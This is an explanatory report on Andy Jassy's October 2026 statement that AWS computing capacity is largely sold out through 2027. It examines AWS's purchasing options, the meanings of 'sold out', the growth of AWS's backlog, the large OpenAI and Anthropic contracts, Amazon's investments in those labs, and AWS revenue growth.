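# Andy Jassy's October 2026 statement that AWS cloud capacity is largely sold out through 2027

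## How AWS sells computing capacity, and what "sold out" can mean

On October 23, 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS was sold out of computing capacity for 2026, largely sold out for 2027 and partly sold out for 2028. Speaking on a video podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he attributed this to demand for AI, according to Reuters' *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026).

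Matt Garman runs Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), under Jassy. AWS fills data centers with servers and rents out computing, storage and AI services. Customers can rent machines for anything from a second to several years. AI work needs accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Amazon's own Trainium. Accelerators are needed both to train models and to run trained models to answer requests, which is called inference. The largest buyers are AI labs, the companies that train the leading models, and they buy far more than any ordinary business customer.

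### From multi-year contracts to single requests

Very large customers negotiate with AWS directly. Amazon's standard examples are the AI labs Anthropic and OpenAI, which it says have made "multi-year, multi-gigawatt commitments" to Trainium. Jassy said on the podcast that most server agreements run for five years, according to 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026), a Chinese report on the conversation. In these negotiated contracts, the customer commits to a quantity of computing for a future period, often before the machines or even the building exist. Committed capacity is capacity that a customer has contracted for in advance.

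Everyone else chooses from AWS's standard offerings. The main one is EC2, which rents out virtual servers that AWS calls instances. The simplest way to buy one is on demand. The customer starts an instance, pays by the second and stops at any time. AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options* describes the alternatives. With a Savings Plan, the customer commits to spending a fixed number of dollars per hour for one or three years and gets a lower price. Spot instances are idle servers offered at a steep discount for work that can be interrupted.

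Some of these long-term commitments, such as Savings Plans, do not reserve any capacity, according to AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*. A Reserved Instance that covers a whole region doesn't either, despite its name. To reserve capacity, a customer has to tie a Reserved Instance to one Availability Zone (a group of data centers within a region) or create a Capacity Reservation. A company that has done neither can be committed to three years of spending and still find no server available when it needs one.

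Capacity Reservations can start immediately or on a later date, and AWS can turn down requests for a later date. According to AWS's *Concepts for Amazon EC2 Capacity Reservations*, the customer makes such a request 5 to 120 days before the start date and, for most server types, commits to at least 14 days. AWS considers its supply forecast, the size of the order, the length of the commitment and how early the customer asked. It usually answers within five days.

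These future-dated reservations are not available for the server families that carry Nvidia's large training GPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. For those, AWS has a separate product, Capacity Blocks, which reserves a cluster of accelerators for a short job. A customer can book a block up to eight weeks ahead and cannot cancel it, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML* lists a maximum size of 64 instances (512 GPUs or 1,024 Trainium chips) and a maximum length of six months. AWS sets prices according to supply and demand at the time of purchase.

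Customers of Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models from several companies, send requests to a model instead of renting a server. They normally pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock service tiers* describes Priority requests, which cost extra and go ahead of standard ones, and Flex requests, which cost less and wait when traffic is heavy. A customer with steady traffic can instead reserve a fixed number of tokens per minute for one or three months. Batch processing, for work that isn't urgent, costs half the on-demand price. According to AWS's *Capacity and Performance*, batch jobs run only as capacity allows and may not finish; by default, AWS gives up on a job after 24 hours.

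A shortage therefore looks different in each product. On Bedrock, a customer may get slow responses or be throttled, meaning the service limits how many requests it accepts. On EC2, the customer gets an InsufficientInstanceCapacity error when AWS lacks the on-demand capacity to start the server. A similar-looking error, InstanceLimitExceeded, means the customer has reached its own account limit and does not indicate a shortage. Anyone reading complaints about AWS needs to know which error the customer saw.

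### Chips, buildings and power

Jassy told investors in 2025 that capacity "consists of power, data center and chips" (quoted in Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*). AWS can rent out a machine only when it has all three in the same place at the same time, so it can't rent out chips in a warehouse or use a finished data center that is still waiting for its grid connection. The scarcest of the three limits capacity at each site, and a surplus at one site does little for another. AWS can truck spare chips between sites, but spare electricity is much harder to move. Powered capacity means chips that are installed, connected and able to run, and it can be well below the number of chips a company owns.

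The three also take different amounts of time. Jassy said Amazon has to put money into a building about two years before it can use it, but orders servers and network equipment only a few months ahead, 华尔街见闻 reported. So around the time of the podcast, Amazon is deciding roughly how much capacity it can run in late 2028, long before it has to buy the chips. That gap lets Amazon sell 2028 capacity in 2026. It also lets Amazon leave a hall empty and not buy the servers if the customers don't come.

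Companies usually state capacity in gigawatts of electric power. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. If an accelerator draws two kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, a gigawatt can power half a million of them. On that assumption, the largest Capacity Block of GPUs draws about one megawatt, a thousandth of a gigawatt. The AI labs' contracts are far larger than that.

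Power is a convenient unit because a site's power supply mostly stays the same while chips change with every generation. But it measures only the electricity going in, and newer chips do more calculations per watt, so a gigawatt in 2028 should yield more computing than a gigawatt in 2026. Companies also differ in whether they count power under contract, power connected to a site, or power that servers are drawing, so two figures in gigawatts may not be comparable.

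### Three meanings of "sold out"

Sellers of computing use "sold out" in three ways, each of which can be true while the others are false. A hotel, for example, can be sold out tonight because every room has a guest. It can be sold out for next summer because tour operators have booked the rooms, including those in an unfinished wing. Or the owner may just mean that more people want rooms at the posted rate than the hotel can take.

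"Sold out" can mean that AWS's machines are full today, which a customer can test by trying to start a server. "Full" is ambiguous, though, because a rented machine isn't necessarily busy. Customers pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it, so a data center can be fully rented and partly idle.

"Sold out" can also mean that the seller has promised future capacity to particular customers through forward contracts, even though some servers may be free now. How reliable the claim is depends on details that outsiders seldom see, such as whether customers can cancel or delay and whether they will be able to pay when the bill arrives. It also depends on the seller's forecast, because "largely sold out" refers to a share of the capacity the seller expects to have, and that forecast can change.

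"Sold out" can also mean that buyers want more at current prices than sellers offer, which economists call excess demand or a shortage. Raising the price would reduce the excess. Capacity Blocks have floating prices, so some of the excess should show up as a higher price, whereas a service with a fixed price has to turn customers away or make them wait. Excess demand is also hard to measure, because a company that needs a thousand GPUs may ask four clouds for them, and each cloud will then report a thousand GPUs of unmet demand.

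Jassy's wording best fits forward contracts, because he was talking mostly about years that had not begun, when the machines could not yet be in use. The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* quotes him as saying that AWS had sold "all the big chunks" while leaving some capacity for on-demand customers and Bedrock. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) also takes him to mean large committed capacity. Future-dated reservations requested on the day of the podcast could start no later than February 2027, so anyone who bought capacity for 2028 must have done so by private contract.

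The part about 2026 is less clear. With ten weeks of the year left, saying that customers had contracted for all of that year's capacity is close to saying that the machines were full. Jassy has also claimed excess demand in different words. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* reported that he said in July that Amazon would not have enough capacity for all the demand it had in 2026. He has also applied the phrase to a product instead of a year. In 2026 he wrote, in a text that Amazon published, that Trainium2, an earlier generation of Amazon's chip, had "largely sold out", which can happen while a chip's successor is still for sale.

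### An invented example

Suppose a cloud provider expects to have 10 gigawatts of capacity next year. Customers have signed long-term contracts for 8.5 gigawatts. The provider holds back 1 gigawatt for on-demand use and has 0.5 gigawatts unsold. These numbers are made up and don't describe AWS.

Committed capacity is 85% of the total. Excluding the on-demand pool, which the provider never meant to sell in long contracts, it is 8.5 out of 9 gigawatts, or about 94%. "Largely sold out" is a fair description in both cases. An AI lab that wants a full gigawatt under a long contract will not get it, because only half a gigawatt is left.

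A start-up that wants 512 GPUs for a month, by contrast, needs only about one megawatt, at two kilowatts per GPU. That is a thousandth of the on-demand pool, so the provider can serve the start-up unless other small customers have filled the pool that week. The pool can fill up on a busy day even if the provider still has half a gigawatt to offer long-term buyers. It can also have plenty of room in a year when every large block is taken.

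If a grid connection is delayed and only 9 gigawatts arrive, the contracts still require 8.5, leaving 0.5 for everything else. The unsold half gigawatt is gone and the on-demand pool is half its planned size, even though no customer has signed a new contract. To keep the whole pool, the provider would have to deliver late to some of its contract customers. If all 10 gigawatts arrive but a customer with 2 gigawatts runs out of money, commitments drop to 6.5 gigawatts and the provider has 2.5 gigawatts to sell outside the on-demand pool. How much of a shortage remains then depends on whether other buyers are waiting, and at what price, neither of which can be inferred from the size of the original commitments.

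### Four financial terms

Four measures in Amazon's financial reports reflect its capacity contracts. Backlog is the value of signed contracts for services that AWS has not yet delivered. Run rate is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. AWS's sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 therefore give the annual run rate of $184 billion that Amazon (2026) announced. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as land, buildings, chips and servers. Free cash flow, as Amazon defines it, is cash from its operations minus its purchases of property and equipment, net of proceeds from incentives and from sales of those assets.

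The four figures change at different times. When a customer signs a contract in 2026 for computing that AWS will deliver in 2028, the backlog rises immediately and the run rate doesn't change. Capital expenditure on the building, and later on the servers, then reduces free cash flow while the customer may have paid little or nothing. Revenue from the new machines starts only once AWS has switched them on and begun to deliver, and from then on the part of the backlog from that contract shrinks.

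## What Jassy said in October 2026 and in the months before

Jassy made the statement in an hour-long conversation with Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Erik Torenberg, a general partner there. The episode is titled "Amazon CEO Andy Jassy on the $220 Billion AI Buildout", and the $220 billion is Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026. Jassy made the remark about capacity while answering a question about how he would know if Amazon was building too much.

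### The exchange

Reuters and The Information quoted a few sentences of the conversation in English. Two Chinese publications translated far more of it. 叶's 华尔街见闻 report, *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，增速是AWS初期的数百倍，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求*, includes a Chinese transcript, and 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026) is an edited version of the interview.

In the transcript, the interviewer recalled that in the early days of AWS, Amazon built first and hoped customers would come. The interviewer said Amazon was now building again on a much larger scale, and so fast that investors doubted the world had enough money to pay for it. Investors had already grown nervous about the debt and shares of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. The interviewer asked how much building would be too much and, in 虎嗅网's version, calculated that Amazon was spending about $600 million per day.

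Jassy replied that he wished there were a formula. He said Amazon hadn't known whether people would use AWS when it started the business. He then compared early AWS, which reached an annual run rate of about $60 million in its first three years, with AWS's AI business, which passed $25 billion in its first three. The AI business had an advantage in this comparison because it could sell to AWS's existing customers from the start.

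His more direct evidence was that Amazon would leave a good deal of demand unmet even after spending $220 billion in 2026. The Information quoted him as saying that capacity for 2026 was "obviously at this point sold out" and that 2027 was "largely sold out". He said Amazon always leaves "a certain amount for on demand" and for Bedrock and EC2, but had "largely sold out all the big chunks". "A good chunk" of 2028 capacity had also been sold.

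Jassy used "largely" twice, once for the year 2027 and once for the big chunks within it, so a few large blocks may still have been for sale. He did not say how large the reserve for smaller customers is. The word "always" suggests that AWS keeps such a reserve every year. If so, the reserve is not evidence of how scarce capacity will be in 2027.

Jassy also said that Amazon "could invest a lot more" and that this "wouldn't be a bad use of capital". Reuters connected these remarks with the sold-out capacity of 2026, while 虎嗅网 placed them later, after a prediction that supply will stay tight for several years. The later placement makes more sense because, with a two-year lead time, extra money for buildings in October 2026 could add no capacity in 2026 and little in 2027.

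### How the headlines changed the claim

Jassy said that on-demand customers could still rent servers from AWS before 2028. Someone who read only the Reuters headline, "Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says", would think that nobody could, because it omits the word "largely", which appears in the story's first sentence.

叶 wrote in the summary above the Chinese report that AI computing is largely sold out through 2028, but Jassy said this only about "a good chunk" of 2028. That phrase could mean a fifth or a half, and 虎嗅网 translated it as "part" in one place and "a large part" in another.

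InfoQ's headline came closest, keeping "largely" and mentioning the reserve for on-demand use. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026) kept the point about size, but "Capacity Blocks" is also AWS's name for its short-term reservations, and Jassy was talking about contracts for whole years.

### The barbell

Jassy described demand for AI as a barbell. One end is the AI labs, which use more computing than he has ever seen anyone use, and a handful of very popular AI applications. The other end is ordinary companies that use AI to save money or get more done, for example by automating customer service, detecting fraud or handling routine paperwork. The middle is the software that companies already run their daily business on, and he said most of it hardly uses AI yet.

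He expects that to change within five to seven years, but the two Chinese versions differ on how much. According to 叶, he predicted that nearly all existing business applications will make heavy use of inference, while according to 虎嗅网, he said that many, if not most, will.

Jassy had made similar points before the podcast. In his 2025 letter to shareholders, he wrote that early AI workloads "focus on productivity and cost avoidance", with customer service as his first example. That July, Fortune (2025) reported his view that companies were just starting to think about deploying AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

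In Jassy's account, price is the main thing holding back the middle. Inference has become cheaper in recent years but is still "an order of magnitude too expensive", a phrase that 叶 gives in English. Most business software runs on ordinary processors. A company that wants to add AI to it has to rewrite it for accelerators, and few will bother if the new version costs far more to run than the old one. Jassy gave this as the main reason Amazon designs its own Trainium chips.

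Better chips alone won't make inference ten times cheaper soon. In his 2026 shareholder letter, Jassy wrote that Trainium3 had 30% to 40% better price-performance than Trainium2. At 40% per generation, a tenfold drop in the cost of computing would take seven generations. Trainium3 began shipping at the start of 2026, and he expected Trainium4 to be widely available in late 2027, so seven generations at that pace would take about twelve years. To meet his timetable, inference would need to get most of the saving from other sources, such as smaller models and better software.

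AWS can sell out of capacity that is ten times too expensive for most production applications because the labs will pay today's prices. The barbell therefore means that the claim about 2027 depends on a small number of very large buyers. It also suggests a weakness in Jassy's case for building. If the labs needed less computing in 2027 or 2028, production applications would not be ready to take their place, because Jassy doesn't expect many of those applications until the early 2030s. The labs' long contracts are meant to protect Amazon against this, provided the labs can pay.

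### Whether AWS would take capacity from older customers

The interviewer then said that chips, memory and racks were scarce and that the leading labs would pay almost anything for them. He asked whether AWS was tempted to take back capacity that older customers were renting cheaply and sell it to the labs at a premium. 叶's transcript attributes a version of this idea to Jassy, in a montage of clips that opens the episode. In 虎嗅网's version, it is plainly the interviewer's suggestion, and Jassy rejects it.

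He granted that the idea made some financial sense but said AWS would never do it. Some customers had run their businesses on AWS for well over a decade, he said, and squeezing them or raising their prices for a short-term gain would undermine the trust that AWS depends on. As a precedent, he cited the pandemic, when AWS sent engineers to help customers reduce their cloud bills. He said this slowed AWS's growth for a while but won lasting loyalty.

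According to EconoTimes, he also said AWS has to decide how much high-bandwidth memory to buy for accelerators and how much ordinary memory to buy for its core cloud servers. Both kinds are scarce. So a customer could keep all its existing servers but be unable to get enough new ones to grow, because the memory or the electricity went to AI. Jassy said AWS would look after older customers' growth as well, but that part of the promise is much harder to keep, and it is harder for a customer to prove that AWS has broken it.

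Amazon had turned down an order of this sort once before. Two large customers asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 capacity on Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Jassy said in his 2026 letter that Amazon couldn't agree because other customers needed the capacity. Graviton is not an AI accelerator, so the shortage had reached ordinary computing by then, or at least some large customers feared that it would.

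### From February to October

Jassy had been talking about tight capacity all year, and his wording grew stronger. CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy* reported that early in 2026 he told investors AWS had added 3.9 gigawatts of power in twelve months and expected to double its power by the end of 2027. He said AWS was adding capacity as fast as it could. He spoke of selling out only for chips, saying that Trainium was "fully subscribed" and that he expected customers to commit to nearly all the supply of Trainium3 by the middle of the year.

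In his shareholder letter of April 9, Jassy wrote that AWS could be growing faster and that "we still have capacity constraints that yield unserved demand". Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed, somewhat ahead of his forecast that winter. Customers had also reserved "a significant chunk" of Trainium4, which most of them would not be able to use for about eighteen months, until late 2027 or later.

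In the letter's best-known line, Jassy wrote that Amazon was not investing about $200 billion in 2026 "on a hunch". In support, he said that customers had made commitments covering "a substantial portion" of what AWS would spend that year, much of which would start to earn money in 2027 and 2028. He named only one of these customers, OpenAI, and described the other agreements as complete but unannounced, or "deep in process". He didn't say how much of the total came from agreements still in process, which were not yet sales.

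Amazon had just raised its spending plan to $220 billion because memory and other parts had become more expensive. Jassy said on July 30 that even this would leave demand unmet in 2026, and he believed that this would "also be true in 2027", CRN reported. He called the demand that AWS already had for 2028 "striking".

In July Jassy had said that customers wanted more than AWS could supply, and that he believed this would also be true in 2027. On the podcast twelve weeks later, in October, he said that AWS had sold most of its 2027 capacity. The October claim is stronger because it is about signed contracts. AWS may have signed several very large contracts in between, or Jassy may have been describing much the same order book in the looser language of a podcast. Any such contracts signed by the end of September should appear in the backlog that Amazon reported on October 29.

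Jassy's statements were consistent over about nine months. That is some evidence for them, since a chief executive who was guessing would probably have had to backtrack at least once. But they all come from him, so they don't corroborate each other.

### How far to trust a chief executive

Jassy is well placed to know how much capacity AWS has sold. He ran AWS before he ran Amazon, and he can see which contracts customers have signed, when AWS has to deliver and how much it expects to build. Nobody outside the company can see all of that. US securities law also forbids executives to mislead investors about important facts, on podcasts as well as earnings calls, so he would be taking a real risk if he said AWS had sold most of its 2027 capacity when it had sold, for example, a third.

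The law does much less to prevent vague statements. Jassy's statement includes no gigawatt figures, percentages or customer names. "Largely" could mean 70 percent or 97 percent, and the difference may decide whether an AI lab that needs a gigawatt can buy from AWS at all. According to 虎嗅网, he mentioned OpenAI's multi-gigawatt commitment to Trainium elsewhere in the interview, but that is one customer's total and can't be converted into a share of AWS's supply in any particular year.

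Jassy also had to defend Amazon's spending. When he wrote his April letter, free cash flow had fallen from $38 billion to $11 billion in a year. GeekWire called the letter "a data-heavy defense" of Amazon's biggest bets, and Quartz (2026) also read it as a defense. The Daily Upside was blunter about his insistence that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity: "Of course, he has to say that." By the time of his October statement, free cash flow over the previous twelve months had turned negative, and Amazon was six days from reporting its third-quarter results. A chief executive in that position wants investors to believe that customers have already reserved the capacity in the new data centers.

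Saying that capacity is scarce can help sales too, because customers who fear that it will run out tend to sign earlier and negotiate less. Scarcity also gives Amazon a convenient explanation for why AWS isn't growing faster.

On the other hand, if AWS had plenty of unsold capacity, saying this would risk losing its biggest potential customers. A lab that wants a large block for 2027 and hears that AWS has hardly any left will call Microsoft or Google. This is a good reason to believe the core of the claim, that AWS had few large blocks left to sell. It is a weaker reason to believe that the shortage is as severe as the headlines suggest, because Jassy was careful to tell smaller customers that AWS would still have room for them.

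The hosts had a stake in the subject, since a16z invests in AI companies. The page for a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) lists posts announcing investments in Cognition and TypeSafe AI, and Horowitz co-signed the TypeSafe AI announcement. AWS says in an article about Horowitz on its own site that many of the firm's companies build on AWS. These companies suffer if computing is scarce or expensive, but they benefit if investors believe that demand for AI is enormous, so it's hard to say which answer a16z would have preferred. The questions about overbuilding and older customers were reasonably tough, but in 虎嗅网's edited version the interviewer goes straight from "sold out" to the older customers without asking how much of 2027 was left.

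### What would make the claim checkable

Amazon could settle most of this by stating how many gigawatts it expects to have running in 2027 and in 2028, what share of them customers have contracted for, and how much it is holding back for on-demand use and Bedrock. It would also help to know how much of the contracted share belongs to the two or three largest customers, and whether they can cancel or postpone. Amazon's filings give a total for the services customers have contracted for, but EconoTimes points out that they don't match that total to capacity year by year.

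Jassy came closer to a testable claim after the results on October 29. Bishop (2026), in *Andy Jassy's prediction*, reported that he expects AWS's revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Early in the year, he had promised to double AWS's power by the end of 2027, which means growth of about 41% a year if he was counting from the end of 2025. His revenue forecast fits the claim that AWS is sold out, because AWS would grow at roughly that rate if it sold its new power as fast as it arrived, at about the same revenue per gigawatt.

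It would be an imperfect test, though. If AWS grows by only 25% in 2027, weak demand could be the cause, but so could late grid connections, even with a long queue of customers. And AWS could reach 40% growth partly by raising prices.

New contracts would be a better test of Jassy's statement. If AWS announces in the spring of 2027 that it has sold a customer several gigawatts for delivery that same year, then it had more left to sell than Jassy implied, it built more than it expected, or another customer gave up capacity.

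## Contracts, backlog and revenue: who has bought the capacity

Outsiders can't read AWS's contracts, but Amazon publishes their total value every quarter. On October 29, six days after the podcast, Jassy told investors that this backlog had reached $578 billion, up $82 billion in three months (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). AWS's revenue in those months was $46 billion, some of which came from delivering the old backlog. If nobody cancelled anything, customers therefore signed new contracts worth between $82 billion and $128 billion. At that rate, AWS could well have sold most of its large blocks of capacity.

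Jassy had made a similar claim on Amazon's July 30 call with investors. An analyst asked whether Amazon could start to slow its spending on data centers in 2027. Jassy answered that most of 2027 capacity was "largely reserved" and that customers had already reserved "quite a bit of capacity" for 2028, according to Statementdog's transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The October statement therefore probably covered mostly the same contracts, plus those signed in the following quarter.

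### The backlog since 2025

The backlog has nearly tripled in a year. The table's last column divides the backlog by AWS's run rate to express it in years of current sales.

| Quarter | Backlog | AWS revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Backlog in years of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $200 billion | $33.0 billion | 20% | 1.5 |
| Q4 2025 | $244 billion | $35.6 billion | 24% | 1.7 |
| Q1 2026 | $364 billion | $37.6 billion | 28% | 2.4 |
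| Q2 2026 | $496 billion | $42.2 billion | 36.7% | 2.9 |
| Q3 2026 | $578 billion | $46.0 billion | 39.3% | 3.1 |

The $200 billion figure, from MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), excludes deals that AWS had reached in October 2025 but not yet announced. The figure for the end of 2025 comes from Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, and the figure for the end of March comes from its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. Jassy gave the $496 billion figure on the July call, and Chen (2026) reported the same number in *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*.

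The backlog equals 3.1 years of sales, but AWS has not necessarily sold everything until late 2029. Amazon counts only contracts with an original term of more than one year, so servers rented by the second and one-year plans add to revenue but not to the backlog. The backlog also covers every kind of service, including storage and databases, and a small part of it may not belong to AWS, since Amazon describes it as "primarily related to AWS".

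The average time left on the contracts also rose, from 4.1 years at the end of 2025 to 5.5 years three months later. If customers used their commitments at an even pace, $244 billion over 4.1 years would come to about $60 billion a year, and $364 billion over 5.5 years to about $66 billion. So the backlog grew by 49% in that quarter, mostly because customers committed for longer, while the amount per year grew by only about 11%. The pace won't be even, because AI contracts tend to start small and grow as AWS switches on new sites, so this method understates the later years. The comparison is still a good reason not to read the growth of the backlog as growth in demand for 2027.

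Customers had paid for very little of this backlog in advance. At the end of March, Amazon had received about $25 billion for services it had not yet delivered, including Prime memberships. That figure had hardly changed since December, although the backlog had grown by $120 billion. Amazon also warns in the filing that the amount and timing of the revenue depend on "customer usage and our performance", both of which can continue past the contract's original term.

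### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI has made the largest commitment that Amazon has disclosed. It first signed a multi-year contract for $38 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, the two companies added $100 billion over eight years, for a total of $138 billion. Amazon (2026) said when it reported its first-quarter results that OpenAI would use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027.

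Amazon says it and Anthropic amended their commercial agreement after March 31, so the March backlog of $364 billion can't include Anthropic's new commitment. Belcourt, a site that publishes machine-written summaries of earnings calls, also lists the deal as excluded and puts it at more than $100 billion. Amazon puts the power involved at up to 5 gigawatts. The backlog then rose by $132 billion in the second quarter, about what one would expect if it included the Anthropic contract and a normal quarter's worth of other business.

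Together the two labs could use 7 gigawatts. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power in the twelve months that Jassy described to investors in early 2026, so at that pace it would need almost two years to supply these two customers alone. AWS is building faster now, and the labs will take the capacity in stages over years that Amazon hasn't specified. But two orders of this size could fill much of what AWS adds in 2027 and 2028, which makes Jassy's remark about the "big chunks" credible.

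The 5 gigawatts may be the maximum Anthropic can use rather than the amount it plans to use. If OpenAI's additional $100 billion pays for 2 gigawatts over eight years, a gigawatt costs about $6 billion a year. At that price, $100 billion would pay for 5 gigawatts for only a little over three years. Anthropic may pay less per gigawatt, or it may expect to use less than 5 gigawatts for most of the contract. The two agreements may also include different services, in which case their prices per gigawatt aren't comparable.

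Both labs' contracts include obligations about the performance of AWS's chips. Amazon doesn't explain these in the filing, but such a clause would normally give the customer some remedy if the chips were slower than promised. This matters most for 2028 capacity, because some of it will run on a chip that AWS hasn't started to deliver.

MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) lists Meta among the companies adopting Graviton processors, so its known order is for ordinary computing. The list of new AWS agreements that Amazon published in October also includes Meta, along with Nvidia, OpenAI, Salesforce, Oracle and Verizon. Amazon didn't give amounts or say which of the agreements involve AI. The list is evidence that AWS keeps signing large companies, but it doesn't show how much capacity they took.

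### Trainium reservations

In his April letter, Jassy described Trainium2 and Trainium3 as nearly sold out and Trainium4 as partly reserved, without giving percentages. On its first-quarter earnings call later that month, Amazon said its Trainium commitments totaled more than $225 billion, according to MarketBeat.

If none of the $225 billion in Trainium commitments came from the new Anthropic contract, Trainium made up 62% of AWS's March backlog. If the figure did include Anthropic's $100 billion or more, it should be compared with a backlog of about $464 billion, and the share falls to 48%. Either way, Amazon's own chips account for about half of the backlog or more, and the largest customers for them are two AI labs.

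The Trainium4 reservations also support what Jassy said about 2028. Amazon expects to start delivering the chip in 2027, so most customers who had reserved it by April had in effect reserved capacity for 2028. By then, half a year before the podcast, customers had already begun to reserve the "good chunk" of 2028 capacity that Jassy mentioned.

Demand has kept growing since then. On the October call, Jassy said that revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton had each grown more than twentyfold in a year. The base was small, at least for Trainium. A rise from about $10 billion to over $225 billion would be more than twentyfold, and most of it could come from the two labs' contracts. The Graviton number is more interesting because Graviton has a much broader set of customers. Amazon says that 98% of the 1,000 largest EC2 customers use it, and that commitments nearly tripled in the second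 quarter alone.

Jassy also said that Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips outside AWS from the end of 2027, because customers keep asking for them. Even though Amazon can't meet demand from its own cloud customers, the plan makes sense if it expects to be able to get more chips by then than its powered buildings can hold, since a buyer with its own data center needs only the chip.

### How much of the backlog comes from two labs

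Amazon describes the backlog as diversified but doesn't publish a breakdown by customer. As a rough estimate, OpenAI's $138 billion and Anthropic's $100 billion together make up $238 billion, or 41%, of the $578 billion backlog at the end of September.

The true share could be lower because AWS has already delivered some of OpenAI's first contract, and that part has left the backlog. It could be higher because Anthropic's deal is for more than $100 billion, Anthropic was a large AWS customer before it signed, and OpenAI has signed another agreement since July. The disclosed amounts support only a range of about 35% to 50%.

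The two labs may account for an even larger share of the backlog's recent growth. The backlog rose by $334 billion between December and September, and OpenAI's extension and Anthropic's new contract could explain $200 billion of that, or 60%. Amazon has some basis for calling the backlog diversified, because subtracting both labs' disclosed commitments still leaves $340 billion, well above the entire backlog at the end of 2025. But a supplier wouldn't normally describe its order book that way when two customers in the same young industry account for about two-fifths of it, since a drop in demand for AI models would hit both at once.

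### Customers that Amazon finances

Amazon also owns part of both labs. Skeptics call this circular financing, in which Amazon invests in a lab, the lab spends the money at AWS, and Amazon reports the spending as demand. If Amazon were the labs' main source of money, it would have funded the purchase of some of the capacity it describes as sold out.

According to Amazon's filing, the company invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and another $5 billion after March 2026, and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. That further money becomes available in stages, only as AWS delivers agreed amounts of computing. Anthropic can then take it in cash in exchange for notes or shares, and can use the cash to pay its AWS bill. Of all the arrangements, this one comes closest to the circular financing that skeptics describe, because the available financing grows as AWS delivers the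 computing that it can pay for.

Amazon bought $15 billion of OpenAI preferred stock in the first quarter of 2026 and committed to buy $35 billion more. It must invest the remainder once OpenAI meets certain milestones or goes public, and it may do so earlier. The obligation lapses if Amazon hasn't invested it by the end of 2028.

In total, Amazon could put as much as $83 billion into the two labs, of which it had paid $28 billion by the time of the filing. The labs have promised to spend at least $238 billion at AWS. Some of Amazon's money does return to it this way, but even if the labs spent all of it at AWS, it would cover about 35% of their commitments, too little to account for most of the order book. They would have to get the rest from their own customers and other investors.

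Amazon's money could matter much more in the early years. OpenAI's $100 billion extension averages $12.5 billion a year, so the full $50 billion from Amazon would cover the first four years. A lab could pay its AWS bills through 2028 largely with Amazon's money and struggle to pay only after that, so prompt payment in 2027 would be weak evidence that it can afford the whole contract.

Jassy's answer to worries about overbuilding relies on the short lead time for servers. "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital," he said in July. That protects Amazon if a lab backs out before delivery, but not once the servers are running, and it doesn't address where the labs' money comes from. In October he added that AWS is a long-term platform for many kinds of customers, unlike companies that just host GPUs, and that its returns don't depend on scarcity.

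Amazon's accounts contain a better defense. Amazon raised the value of its private shareholdings by $12.3 billion in the first quarter, mainly because of its Anthropic stock, and it makes such adjustments when it can observe a new price. That suggests other investors were willing to pay more for Anthropic, and so that Anthropic had other sources of money.

Amazon's stakes increase what it could lose. If Anthropic failed, AWS would lose one of its two largest customers and Amazon would write off holdings it valued at about $74 billion at the end of March. Gains on these holdings also inflate Amazon's profit. In *Amazon postQ*, Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) note that second-quarter net income included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, primarily from investments. AWS's revenue and operating income exclude those gains, so they are the safer figures to use.

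### Revenue growth

In mid-2025 AWS was growing by 18% a year, and Jassy had to explain to analysts why Microsoft's cloud was growing by 34% and Google's by 32%, as Fortune reported. AWS's growth has accelerated in every quarter since, reaching 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in nearly five years.

AWS earned an operating profit of $17.8 billion in that quarter, a margin of 39%, about the same as in the second quarter. If many of its new machines stood idle, their depreciation would push the margin down. A steady margin during a fast expansion suggests that customers are paying for the capacity soon after it starts up. Jassy makes the same point in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), which quotes him as saying that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up".

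One chip every 14 seconds is about 2.25 million a year. At two kilowatts each, they would need 4.5 gigawatts, somewhat more than AWS added in 2025. The claim is at least consistent with Amazon's other numbers, although Trainium chips may need less than two kilowatts each.

AWS added $4.6 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $3.8 billion in the third, so quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 12% to 9%. Weaker demand could explain the slowdown, but so could limited supply, since AWS can sell only the capacity it has running and new sites open at an uneven rate.

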